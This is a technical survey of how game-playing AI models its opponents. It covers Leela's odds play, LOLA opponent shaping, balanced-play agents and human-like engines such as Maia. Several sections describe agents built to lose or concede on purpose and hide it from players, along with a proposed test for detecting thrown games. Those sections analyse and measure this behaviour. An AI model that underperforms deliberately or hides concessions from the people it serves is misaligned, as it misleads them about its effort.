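Leela Chess Zero's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equal players. The project's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the players' ratings and the engine adjusts these chances to match. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, describes this as telling Leela that its opponent is rated, for example, 400 points lower. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 91% in an ordinary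 game.

The following made-up numbers show how such an adjustment can change the choice of move. A draw counts as half a win throughout.

| | Win / draw / loss, equal opponent | Expected score | Win / draw / loss, weaker opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet move** | 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.50 | 20% / 75% / 5% | 0.575 |
| **Sharp move** | 35% / 20% / 45% | 0.45 | 55% / 20% / 25% | 0.65 |

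For knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and a lead of 250 points. With similar settings, Leela played reasonably well even when it started without a rook and a knight, but poorly when it started without a bishop. Sadler observes on his website that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves. The engine often has to make its position objectively worse, by sacrificing another pawn or two, to create winning chances.

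Contempt solves only part of the problem, because it changes how Leela evaluates positions but not which moves the network suggests for either side. The search still finds combinations that a player of the assumed rating would miss. Leela's developers therefore trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play.

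According to a contributor to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one network plays a piece down against a human-like network, and the two never swap colours. The new network thus learns to predict odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. The contributor used about 100,000 games for each kind of odds at first, and later more than 400,000. The human-like networks can also serve as opponents at a chosen level.

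### Keeping the modelled opponent weak during search

Leela's search also had to change, because an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search examines the opponent's moves as thoroughly as the program's own. The longer it runs, the better the replies it predicts, so a model of a fallible human gradually turns back into a model of a very strong engine.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) prevents this by freezing the opponent's expected replies. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a set number of visits. It then records how often it has tried each reply and from then on samples replies in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. The search continues to improve the agent's own moves as usual.

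Suppose Leela sets a trap in which the opponent's natural reply loses and the refutation wins. The search tries the natural reply in four of its first five visits and the refutation in one. An ordinary search soon finds that the refutation is better and gives it almost all further visits, so the estimated chance that the trap works falls from 80% towards 0. With frozen replies, the estimate stays at 80%. This is useful if the early visits resemble human choices, and the training against human-like networks is meant to make them do so.

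Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent. A node is a position added to the search.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation made the ordinary search worse after a certain point, so Leela's developers had limited it to around 800 nodes at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The comparison uses only one opponent, but it isolates the effect of the assumption about the opponent's replies better than a match against a person could. Joshi also reports that the change added about 150 Elo points to the bots' results against people online.

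Assuming a weak opponent does harm when the opponent is strong. Joshi had copies of Leela play each other in ordinary chess, with 1,000 nodes a move and 100 games at each setting. With ordinary search, most games were draws. When the search froze the replies after a single visit, wins and losses outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. Each copy chose moves that would work against a weak opponent, but its opponent was as strong as itself. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, because an agent has to become exploitable to exploit someone else.

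### Results against grandmasters

Before it had the specialised networks, Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds in March 2024. With them, it beat Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, and Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. The table gives later results. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Date | Leela started without | Time limit | Leela's score |
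|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | A knight | 60+30 | 3.5 of 8 |
| Fabiano Caruana | Early 2025 | A knight | 3+2 | 8.5 of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | A knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | By July 2025 | A rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| Jeffery Xiong | By March 2026 | A queen (Xiong started without a knight) | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Benjamin had an hour for each game, while Leela moved almost instantly because of its node limit. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, from the news site VnExpress, reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a type that has long troubled engines. He later drew by repeating moves even when he was ahead in a game, because he was leading the match. In one later game, Leela passed up a draw by repetition and played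 a weaker move that kept the game going.

Caruana's result comes from a forum thread about the Benjamin match, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Nakamura did better than his peers. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. In 14 games at rook odds, Nakamura won two and drew five, although he had the first move in eight of them. He drew a separate match at queen odds, played at an even faster pace.

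Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for winning more games than he lost in 30 consecutive games. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan, Keith Arkell, Max Warmerdam and Jorden van Foreest also tried but failed, though van Foreest played only three games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) notes that Leela often steered for closed positions, where its opponents struggled to see how to win without giving material back. Beating it generally took more than 70 moves. Xiong credited his success to practice against the queen-odds bot, so people can also learn to exploit the bot's habits.

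The time control matters a great deal in all these games. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem faced Leela at rook odds with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. At the same odds, but mostly with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move, it had performed at 2909 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at the slower speed Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

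The Jerusalem results also show an error in Leela's model of its opponent. Its settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds. When the opening goes badly, Leela's expected score against such an opponent drops below a half and a draw looks attractive, so it often allows an early repetition. Against a weaker player it would do better to continue. This helps explain why Leela's performance was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field, because the stronger players declined the draws that weaker ones accepted.

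Most of these figures come from the people who run the bots. The matches show that the complete system can overcome large handicaps against very strong players, especially in fast games. Because they test the network, search and hardware together, they don't show how much of that strength comes from modelling human mistakes. Joshi's comparison is better evidence on that question. Other designers instead model the opponent to keep the game close.

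### Influencing how the opponent learns

An odds network treats its opponent's weaknesses as fixed. If the opponent is learning, an agent can also consider how its play will change the opponent's. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA (Foerster et al., 2017), introduced a method for doing this, known as opponent shaping.

They tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. *LOQA* (2024), a paper on a later method, gives the usual payoffs as pairs, with the agent's payoff first.

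| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, each player does best by defecting, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Over many rounds, a player can reward cooperation by cooperating in return. The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

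An ordinary learner, which this literature calls naive, adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff while the other player's policy stays the same. LOLA instead maximises the payoff it expects after the opponent has taken one such learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable numbers in the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the players' expected payoffs. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, the agent treats the opponent's next step as something that depends on θ₁. In the form given by *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), the agent changes θ₁ in proportion to

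∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ mean the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, η is the size of the opponent's learning step, ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the opponent learns.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero. Defecting gains the opponent 1 whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot affect what the opponent learns, though it can in the repeated game. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x after the opponent cooperates and z after it defects, and the opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. Cooperating loses the opponent 1, but it raises the agent's chance of cooperating next time by x − z, which is worth 2(x − z) to the opponent. The opponent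 will therefore learn to cooperate if x − z is above ½.

All three probabilities start at 0.5. Ordinary learning changes both x and z at a rate of −0.5, because cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 1. LOLA's extra term adds 4η to the rate for x and subtracts 4η from the rate for z. With η = 0.2, the rate for x becomes +0.3 and the rate for z becomes −1.3. The agent now cooperates more often with an opponent who has cooperated and less often with one who has defected, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

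In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most cases. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a similar conditional policy into their Pong agent, but the LOLA agents learned theirs while each maximised its own payoff. LOLA also earned more in the prisoner's dilemma than the other learning methods tested. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is to choose heads or tails at random, two LOLA agents settled at the equilibrium, while two naive learners did not. However, LOLA's results against other methods in that game were only about average.

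LOLA's main fault is that it assumes the other player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also move agents away from a stable pair of policies where ordinary learning would have stayed, because the extra term in its update may not be zero there. Its basic form also requires access to the opponent's parameters, though Foerster and colleagues described another version that estimates them from the opponent's play.

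Later methods address these faults separately. Stable opponent shaping (SOS) blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees. COLA looks for updates that are consistent when both players shape each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* makes the result depend less on how the policy is represented, a dependence that had often stopped LOLA from learning to cooperate when the policies were neural networks. LOQA replaces the opponent's learning step with a simpler model, in which the opponent favours actions it estimates will bring more reward. The agent then influences those estimates through its own play.

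## Aiming at a close game

LOLA and Leela's odds networks take the other player into account to improve their own results. A designer can also design an agent to aim for a close result against its current opponent, which is called balanced play. It is a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, which changes a game's challenge during play according to how the player is doing. Unlike an agent that imitates people of a chosen rating, a balanced agent responds to the state of the game.

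### Why a 50% win rate is not enough

The obvious target, winning half the games, does not ensure close games, because an agent can reach it by winning one game by a wide margin and deliberately losing the next. The table shows three agents in a game decided on points.

| Agent's results | Win rate | Average margin | Average size of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternately wins by 40 and loses by 40 | 50% | 0 | 40 |
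| Alternately wins by 2 and loses by 2 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Loses every game by 2 | 0% | −2 | 2 |

The win rate and the average margin don't distinguish an agent that plays close games from one that alternates between large wins and large losses, because the wins and losses cancel out. The average size of the margin, ignoring who won, does distinguish them. But by that measure alone, an agent that always loses narrowly would score as perfectly balanced. A designer who wants close games that either side may win therefore has to look at both the win rate and the size of the margin.

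Even these two numbers do not show how a game went. An agent could build a 40-point lead, give back 38 points in the last few moves and win by 2, even though its opponent never had a real chance of winning. Some designers therefore reward agents for keeping the game close throughout.

### Rewarding a small difference in health

Fighting games provide a running measure of closeness. Each character starts with a stock of health and loses some with every hit, and whoever has more left when time runs out wins. Noblega, Paes and Clua (2019), in *Towards Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Game Balancing*, trained an agent for such a game using Δ, the agent's health minus the player's. They chose a "balancing constant", BC, and counted a match as balanced while Δ was between 0 and BC. If H is full health, the reward is

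- Δ / H when Δ is below 0,
- Δ / BC when Δ is between 0 and BC,
- −(Δ − BC) / (H − BC) when Δ is above BC.

This reward is highest when the agent leads by exactly BC, and it is 0 when the agent and its opponent are level. "Balanced" here means a modest lead for the agent, which wins the match if it keeps that lead until time runs out.

Noblega and colleagues trained agents against an aggressive scripted opponent, a defensive one, and a mixture of the two. They set BC to 20, 30 and 40 and measured how much of the time each agent stayed in the balanced range. Every agent stayed there at least half the time, except the one facing the aggressive opponent with BC at 20, which fell slightly short. Agents stayed in the range more with a higher BC, but a higher BC also makes the range wider and easier to stay in, so this does not show that their games were closer.

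*Investigating Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2024), by Oliveira and Chaimowicz, added a second objective by combining a reward for matching the player's skill during a fight with a penalty that controls how often the agent wins. Oliveira's later master's thesis, *Aprendizado por reforço para ajuste dinâmico de dificuldade em jogos de luta* (2025), gives the formulas and further results, all from FightingICE, a fighting game that researchers use for AI competitions.

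Oliveira first tried the reward from Noblega and colleagues, but the agent won too often. It won about 75% of its recent matches against a medium and a strong opponent, and all of them against a weak one. It also learned to run away once it reached the balanced range, because every moment there earned a reward and further fighting might change the score.

The new reward is symmetrical. Let B be the agent's lead as a fraction of full health, and let c be the largest lead or deficit that still counts as balanced. The reward is

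- 1 − (B / c)² when B is between −c and c,
- (c − |B|) / (1 − c) otherwise.

The table compares the two rewards at the settings that Oliveira tested against each other.

| Agent's lead, as a share of full health | Noblega and colleagues, range 0 to 30% | Oliveira, range −15% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| −10% | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 1 | −0.18 |
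| 50% | −0.29 | −0.41 |

The agent receives Oliveira's reward only when somebody's health changes, and a small penalty the rest of the time. This removes the incentive to run away. In tests, fighting took up 86% of an average match, compared with 18% under the older reward.

Oliveira set a target range for the agent's win rate over the last 20 matches, because a symmetrical reward does not determine who should win. The agent loses 1 point of reward if its win rate is above the range while it is ahead in health, or below the range while it is behind. With a target of 45% to 55%, it has to win 9 to 11 of the last 20 matches.

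Suppose the agent has won 12. It earns 0.89 − 1 = −0.11 if it leads by 5% of full health, and 0.89 if it trails by 5%. So after a run of wins, the agent does best by falling narrowly behind. Together, the two objectives reward the agent for keeping matches close and for losing some of them on purpose.

Oliveira trained separate agents against opponents ranked 1st, 12th and 24th in a tournament between FightingICE programs. Each agent's recent win rate settled between 45% and 55%, and the average difference in health was close to zero. Designers can also set a different target win rate. Agents with a target of 20% to 30% reached it against all three opponents. With a target of 70% to 80%, the agent facing the middle-ranked opponent, which fights defensively and from a distance, approached the range more slowly than the others. One reason to control the win rate comes from an earlier study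 by Vang, which Oliveira cites, where people who played three versions of a fighting-game agent found the one that won 46% of its matches more realistic and more fun than those that won 51% and 41%.

Against unfamiliar opponents, a small average difference in health did not guarantee an even win rate. After training against the three opponents at once, one agent played 100 matches against a program called MrTwo. Its average health difference was −0.14 points, but it won only 29% of the matches.

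Oliveira suspected that the agent had seen too few fighting styles. To create more, Oliveira next trained three agents against each other and one another's earlier versions, with a bonus for fighting differently from the rest. An agent trained against this collection kept health balanced, within 20% either way, against every tournament opponent except the strongest. But its win rate was in the target range, now 40% to 60%, against only 16 of the 25 opponents. Neither Oliveira nor Noblega and colleagues tested their agents against people.

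### AlphaDDA: weakening a strong program

Most board games have no health bar, so a balanced agent needs another measure of who is ahead. Fujita's AlphaDDA uses its network's prediction of the winner, from −1 to +1, averaged over the last few positions (v̄). AlphaDDA3, as described earlier, seeks positions whose predicted value is the opposite of v̄. AlphaDDA1 and AlphaDDA2 still look for good moves but become worse at finding them when they are ahead.

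AlphaDDA1 changes the number of simulations in its Monte Carlo tree search. It runs

N = 10^(−A(v̄ + B))

simulations, rounded up to a whole number and limited to a maximum. For Connect Four, Fujita set A to 2, B to −1.4 and the maximum to 200, with v̄ averaged over three positions.

| Average value, v̄ | Simulations per move |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | 200 |
| 0.25 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
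| 1 | 7 |

AlphaZero also used 200 simulations in Fujita's tests, so AlphaDDA1 plays at full strength until it is clearly ahead. Fujita found that AlphaZero's strength at Connect Four hardly changed above 40 simulations. The formula gives AlphaDDA1 fewer than 40 only when v̄ exceeds 0.6, so it should not weaken noticeably until then.

AlphaDDA2 weakens its own network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. The probability of switching off a unit is A(v̄ + P₀), limited to between 0 and 0.95, where v̄ is an average value calculated using a copy of the network without dropout. In Connect Four, A is 10 and P₀ is −0.2, so the probability is 0 until v̄ exceeds 0.2 and reaches its limit just below 0.3. A small rise in v̄ can therefore take dropout from off to its maximum.

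Fujita tested the agents against AlphaZero, four Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) programs without a network, two minimax programs that look three moves ahead, and a player that moves at random. The table gives the percentages of wins, losses and draws over 100 games of Connect Four against each opponent.

| Opponent | AlphaDDA1 | AlphaDDA2 | AlphaDDA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2 / 2 / 96 | 1 / 19 / 80 | 0 / 72 / 28 |
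| MCTS, 300 simulations | 22 / 76 / 2 | 29 / 67 / 4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| MCTS, 200 simulations | 32 / 63 / 5 | 39 / 52 / 9 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| MCTS, 100 simulations | 46 / 54 / 0 | 55 / 42 / 3 | 1 / 98 / 1 |
| MCTS, 50 simulations | 58 / 41 / 1 | 79 / 20 / 1 | 2 / 95 / 3 |
| Minimax1 | 69 / 30 / 1 | 73 / 27 / 0 | 0 / 99 / 1 |
| Minimax2 | 68 / 32 / 0 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 4 / 96 / 0 |
| Random player | 98 / 2 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 46 / 49 / 5 |

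AlphaDDA1 came closest to balance overall. It lost 76% of its games to the strongest plain search but only 2% to AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero is a much better player. The formula suggests that AlphaDDA1 seldom gets ahead of AlphaZero and so keeps searching at full strength, but does get ahead of the plain search, cuts its search short and then misses threats.

Fujita counts an opponent as matched even with results as uneven as 22% wins and 76% losses. By this loose standard, AlphaDDA1 failed to match only the random player, in all three games, and Minimax2 in 6×6 Othello, where it won 96% of games. AlphaDDA2 failed to match either of these opponents in 6×6 Othello or Connect Four. Neither agent could play badly enough to match the random player, because AlphaZero still beats random moves when it runs only one simulation or when dropout disables 95% of the units it applies to.

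AlphaDDA3 had the opposite problem, matching the random player but losing almost every game to the plain searches. According to Fujita, it loses because it gives up its advantage to balance the average value and then cannot recover in the endgame. Its only other near-even result came in 6×6 Othello against Minimax1, where it won 27% of games, lost 44% and drew 29%.

An agent can also have a fairly even overall record while playing much better on one side than the other. In full-size Othello, AlphaDDA1 won 59% of its games against Minimax2 and lost 39%, but it won 90% when it moved first and lost 70% when it moved second. Fujita had tried to prevent this by tuning the settings to reduce the gap between wins and losses for each side separately, but Minimax2 was not among the opponents used for tuning.

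### Minibal: searching for a narrow result

AlphaDDA needs no information about its opponent during a game, but in *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) object that tuning it takes many games against the intended opponent or players of similar skill. Their method needs no such tuning. It searches at full strength and changes which value the search selects.

Minibal-near and Minibal-plus are based on Unbounded Minimax, a search that follows the most promising line first instead of looking a fixed number of moves ahead. The search also records which positions it has solved, meaning that it has worked out their result for certain. Minibal-near aims for a final score as close to 0 as possible. Minibal-plus also aims for a close score but avoids negative ones when it can. Given moves worth +0.8, +0.1 and −0.05, Minibal-near would choose −0.05 and Minibal-plus would choose +0.1.

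| Search | Rule on the agent's turn | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Highest value | +0.8 |
| Minibal-near | Value closest to 0 | −0.05 |
| Minibal-plus | Lowest value that is not negative, or the highest value if all are negative | +0.1 |

All three searches assume that the opponent makes the reply that is worst for the agent. If g(x, y) is the final score when the agent follows strategy x and the opponent follows y, then the lowest score that x can lead to is min_y g(x, y). Minimax chooses x to maximise this score. Minibal-near minimises its absolute value, |min_y g(x, y)|, and Minibal-plus does the same but first rules out negative scores wherever possible.

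Minibal responds to the opponent's mistakes even though it does not model the opponent. Suppose Minibal-plus has a position worth +0.1, and a blunder by the opponent gives it a choice between moves worth +0.9 and +0.05. It plays the move worth +0.05, giving up almost all of the advantage the blunder offered, and it gives up more when the opponent plays worse.

Whether a result counts as narrow depends on how the game is scored. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave based the final score on the value of the pieces in chess, xiangqi (Chinese chess) and international draughts. In Lines of Action, Connect6, Outer-Open Gomoku and Havannah, they based it on the length of the game, although a long game of Connect6 is not necessarily one that either player could have won.

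The searches were tested with 40 evaluation functions trained for each of these seven games. The agent used the 20 strongest and its opponent the 20 weakest. To weaken the opponent further, its functions were taken after 20 days of training instead of 70. Every strong function played every weak one twice, once moving first and once second, for 800 matches per game and 5,600 in all. The opponent used ordinary Unbounded Minimax with one second per move, while the agent's time per move varied from 0.01 to 20 seconds.

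Their main measure, the gain, counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and expresses the average as a percentage. A second measure averages the final scores, which run from −1 to +1. The results with 20 seconds a move were as follows.

| Search | Gain | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 92.68 | 94.77% | 3.14% | 2.09% | 0.59 |
| Minibal-near | −68.95 | 0.50% | 30.05% | 69.45% | −0.21 |
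| Minibal-plus | −2.96 | 21.45% | 54.14% | 24.41% | −0.024 |

(*Minibal* gives 1.19% as Minibal-near's share of wins, but the three shares would then add up to 100.69%. The gain and the other two shares imply 0.50%.)

Minibal-near lost far more often than its designers expected. They suspect that it too often chooses positions in which it is slightly behind, giving even a weak opponent many chances to win, but they have not tested this explanation. They describe its losses as narrow, but the games were not very close. If draws score 0, its average loss was about 0.3, roughly half of minimax's average winning score.

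Minibal-plus came much closer to balance. It was slightly but measurably weaker than its opponents (the 95% margin of error on its gain was 1.95). The weak side's share of wins rose from 2% against minimax to 24%. However, 54% of the games were drawn, so a small gain does not mean each side won about half the time.

The gain and the average score have the same flaw as the 50% win rate. An agent that alternated crushing wins with deliberate losses would score 0 on both. Minibal-plus drew too many games to fit this pattern, but nearly half its games had a winner, and neither measure shows how close those games were. The average absolute value of the final score would be more informative.

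Minibal-plus kept games less close against a much weaker opponent. Its gain against a plain Monte Carlo tree search with no evaluation function was 37.95 at 20 seconds a move, still far below minimax's gain of 100. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave point out that their evaluation functions were trained on games between strong players, so the functions may be inaccurate in the unusual positions that a very weak player creates.

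Reducing the agent's thinking time to one second a move solved the problem in this case. Minibal-plus's gain fell to 2.16, with 27% wins, 48% draws and 25% losses. The same adjustment does not work for minimax, which won 99.64% of its games even at 0.01 seconds a move. But choosing the right time requires knowing roughly how weak the opponent is, so the method loses some of its advantage over AlphaDDA.

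A balanced agent also needs to be stronger than its opponent. If both use the same evaluation function, the balanced agent will tend to lose, because it stays close to a draw while its opponent tries to win. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave therefore suggest first choosing an evaluation function near the user's level and then using Minibal-plus to narrow the remaining gap. They argue that narrower defeats and more frequent wins would keep people playing, but no humans took part in their experiments.

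### Testing for thrown games

An agent that plays to win can still lose a won position by mistake, so such a loss doesn't prove that the agent lost on purpose. As with the slack moves in Go, the test is to compare the move the agent played with the other moves available.

For each game that the agent failed to win, a tester can use a full-strength search to find any point where the agent had a winning move but played a losing one. The tester then checks how the agent's own search rated the losing move. If the agent rated that move as losing and another as winning, it threw the game. If it rated the losing move as winning, it made a mistake, though its designers may have caused the mistake by weakening the agent.

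Small differences should not count, because every estimate contains some error. The tester should also run the same check on a version of the agent that plays to win. Any such cases in that version's games must come from faults in its search or its estimates, so only the additional cases in the balanced agent's games are evidence of its objective.

Two of Fujita's example games show the difference. In one, a game of Othello, AlphaDDA3's average value was 0.83, and its opponent had just played next to an empty corner. Corners are valuable because discs there can't be flipped. AlphaDDA3 could have prepared to take the corner, but it played on the corner's other side and let the opponent take it. The average value fell to −0.61. AlphaDDA3 then chose a better move, and two turns later the average had risen to 0.49. The earlier move still fails the test, because the search preferred it for being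 bad.

In a game of Connect Four, AlphaDDA1 estimated that it was so far ahead that the formula allowed it only seven simulations. This short search missed that its opponent was one move from completing a row of four, so AlphaDDA1 played elsewhere and lost on the next turn. It did not throw the game, since it still estimated that it was winning, but its design caused the mistake by limiting the search. To the opponent, either a mistake like this or a deliberately bad move might look like a strong player suddenly giving the game away.

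Minibal-near fails the test by definition, since it chooses a move worth −0.05 over one worth +0.8. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave accept this but claim that Minibal-plus "cannot intentionally concede wins by design". They explain that it first aims to win and reduces the margin only when it predicts a win.

The claim is wrong about draws, though it is right about defeats as far as the agent's estimates go, because Minibal-plus never chooses a negative value when a positive one is available. A draw has a value of 0, the lowest non-negative value, so under the published rule Minibal-plus prefers a draw to any win. The search even treats a position as solved once it has found a guaranteed draw. Minibal-plus therefore gives up half a point on purpose when it takes a draw instead of a win, and this preference probably contributed to the 54% of games that were drawn.

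Cohen-Solal and Cazenave identify another weakness themselves. Suppose one move leads to a solved win worth +0.8 and another to an unsolved position estimated at +0.1. Minibal-plus plays the second move and may lose if the estimate is wrong. They consider such a loss artificial only when the missed win was trivial, such as checkmate in one move in chess.

Their correction is to play a solved winning move whenever there is one. In further experiments, which they summarise without full results, this raised the gain from −2.96 to 9.82. The correction stops the agent from giving up certain wins, but its results are no longer almost perfectly balanced.

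The correction affects only games in which a solved win appears, and it turns all of them into wins. This adds 1 to the total for each game that would have been drawn and 2 for each that would have been lost. The gain rose by 12.78 percentage points, or about 0.128 per game. Apart from sampling error, the original Minibal-plus therefore failed to win after finding a certain win in between 6.4% of games, if it lost all of them, and 12.8%, if it drew all of them.

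The correction does not apply to unsolved positions. An agent will still pass up a move that it values at +0.9 but has not proved to be winning, and choose a draw or a move valued at +0.05 instead. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also suggest a narrower rule that covers only wins within a certain number of moves, arguing that people would not notice the agent passing up a more distant win. This should keep games closer than the full correction does, but the agent would still make the concessions that the opponent is least likely to detect, which matters if players ought to know when an agent is holding back.

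## Playing at a chosen human level

Level-matched play is meant to reproduce how a person at a chosen level plays, whereas AlphaDDA and Minibal are designed to keep the game close. An agent that plays like a person rated 1500 should beat most beginners easily and lose badly to a master.

Researchers can test such an agent's strength by checking whether it scores against rated opponents as a player rated 1500 would. They can also measure its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which it picks the human's move. An agent may pass one test and fail the other, because players of equal strength can make very different mistakes.

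### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weaker human

The usual way to make a chess engine easier to beat is to limit how far ahead it looks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether this also makes its play more human. The paper compared 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with different depth limits on positions from online games. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Stronger versions also predicted moves better for players of almost every level. The best version of Stockfish for predicting a beginner's moves is therefore the strongest one, even though it plays far better than any beginner.

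A likely reason is that people and engines miss different things. An engine that searches only two moves ahead finds every threat within that range and nothing beyond it. A beginner may miss a capture on the next move but still follow a standard plan that takes ten moves.

Random errors do not solve the problem. *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (2019) weakens a Monte Carlo tree search by changing how it picks a move at the end. If the search has visited move i Nᵢ times, the program plays it with probability

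Nᵢᶻ / (N₁ᶻ + N₂ᶻ + …),

after leaving out moves with very few visits. Suppose the search has visited three moves 60, 30 and 10 times. With z = 2, the program plays them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. With z = −1, it plays them 11%, 22% and 67% of the time, so it usually chooses the worst. The probabilities depend only on the visits, not on whether a person would find the bad move tempting.

*Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (Chen, Shih and Wu, 2025) found that random errors made a Go program weaker but also less like a weak human player. An ordinary search matched 50.35% of human moves, and the randomised version 42.56%. For the weakest players in the test, the figures were 46.87% and 36.64%.

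Another drawback of reducing the number of simulations is that strength does not fall in proportion and collapses below a certain number, as *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* notes.

### Stored stages of training

Designers can save weaker versions of an agent as it learns and use them as opponents. *Skilled Experience Catalogue* (Glavin and Madden, 2018) did this for the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. The agent learned only to aim and fire a rifle, while fixed scripts controlled its other actions. Its reward was 250 for damaging the opponent and −1 for a miss. During 100 half-hour training games against one of the game's built-in bots, it died almost 9,000 times. The researchers stored its policy after every 100 deaths, which gave them 90 versions, including an empty one from before training.

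In later games the agent started with the empty version. When it was more than five kills behind, it loaded a later version after each death, and when it was more than five ahead, it went back to an earlier one. The stored versions provide a range of levels, but the switching rule is meant to keep the score even, so the complete system is an example of balanced play. The table gives kills divided by deaths over 15 games against each bot.

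| Opponent | Learning agent without switching | Agent with stored versions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (weakest) | 3.90 | 1.01 |
| Level 2 | 3.73 | 1.03 |
| Level 3 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Level 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Level 5 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The ratios are close to 1 throughout, but the stored versions do not explain all of them. Against the two weakest bots, the agent never loaded a trained version. At Level 1, it kept the score balanced by erasing what it had just learned, a total of more than 1,900 times. Against the Level 5 bot, which had also been its training opponent, it switched almost immediately to the last version and stayed there. Levels 3 and 4 are therefore the best test of switching between versions. Glavin and Madden did not test the agent against people.

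An early stage of training does not necessarily resemble a human beginner either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play. These versions matched human moves more often than Stockfish did, but none matched one level of player in particular.

### Maia and its successors

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg changed the objective itself. Their program Maia has a network like Leela's, but it is trained on games between people on the chess site Lichess to predict the move that the player made. Training raises the probability of that move whether it was good or bad, so if most players of a certain level blunder in a position, the correct prediction is the blunder. Maia plays without searching, since an ordinary search would replace many such errors with better moves.

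Maia has nine versions, each trained on games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each version is most accurate for players near its own band. The next table shows this pattern in a later comparison from *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which divided players into three groups. The figures are percentages of moves matched.

| Program | Skilled (weakest group) | Advanced | Master |
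|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.7 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

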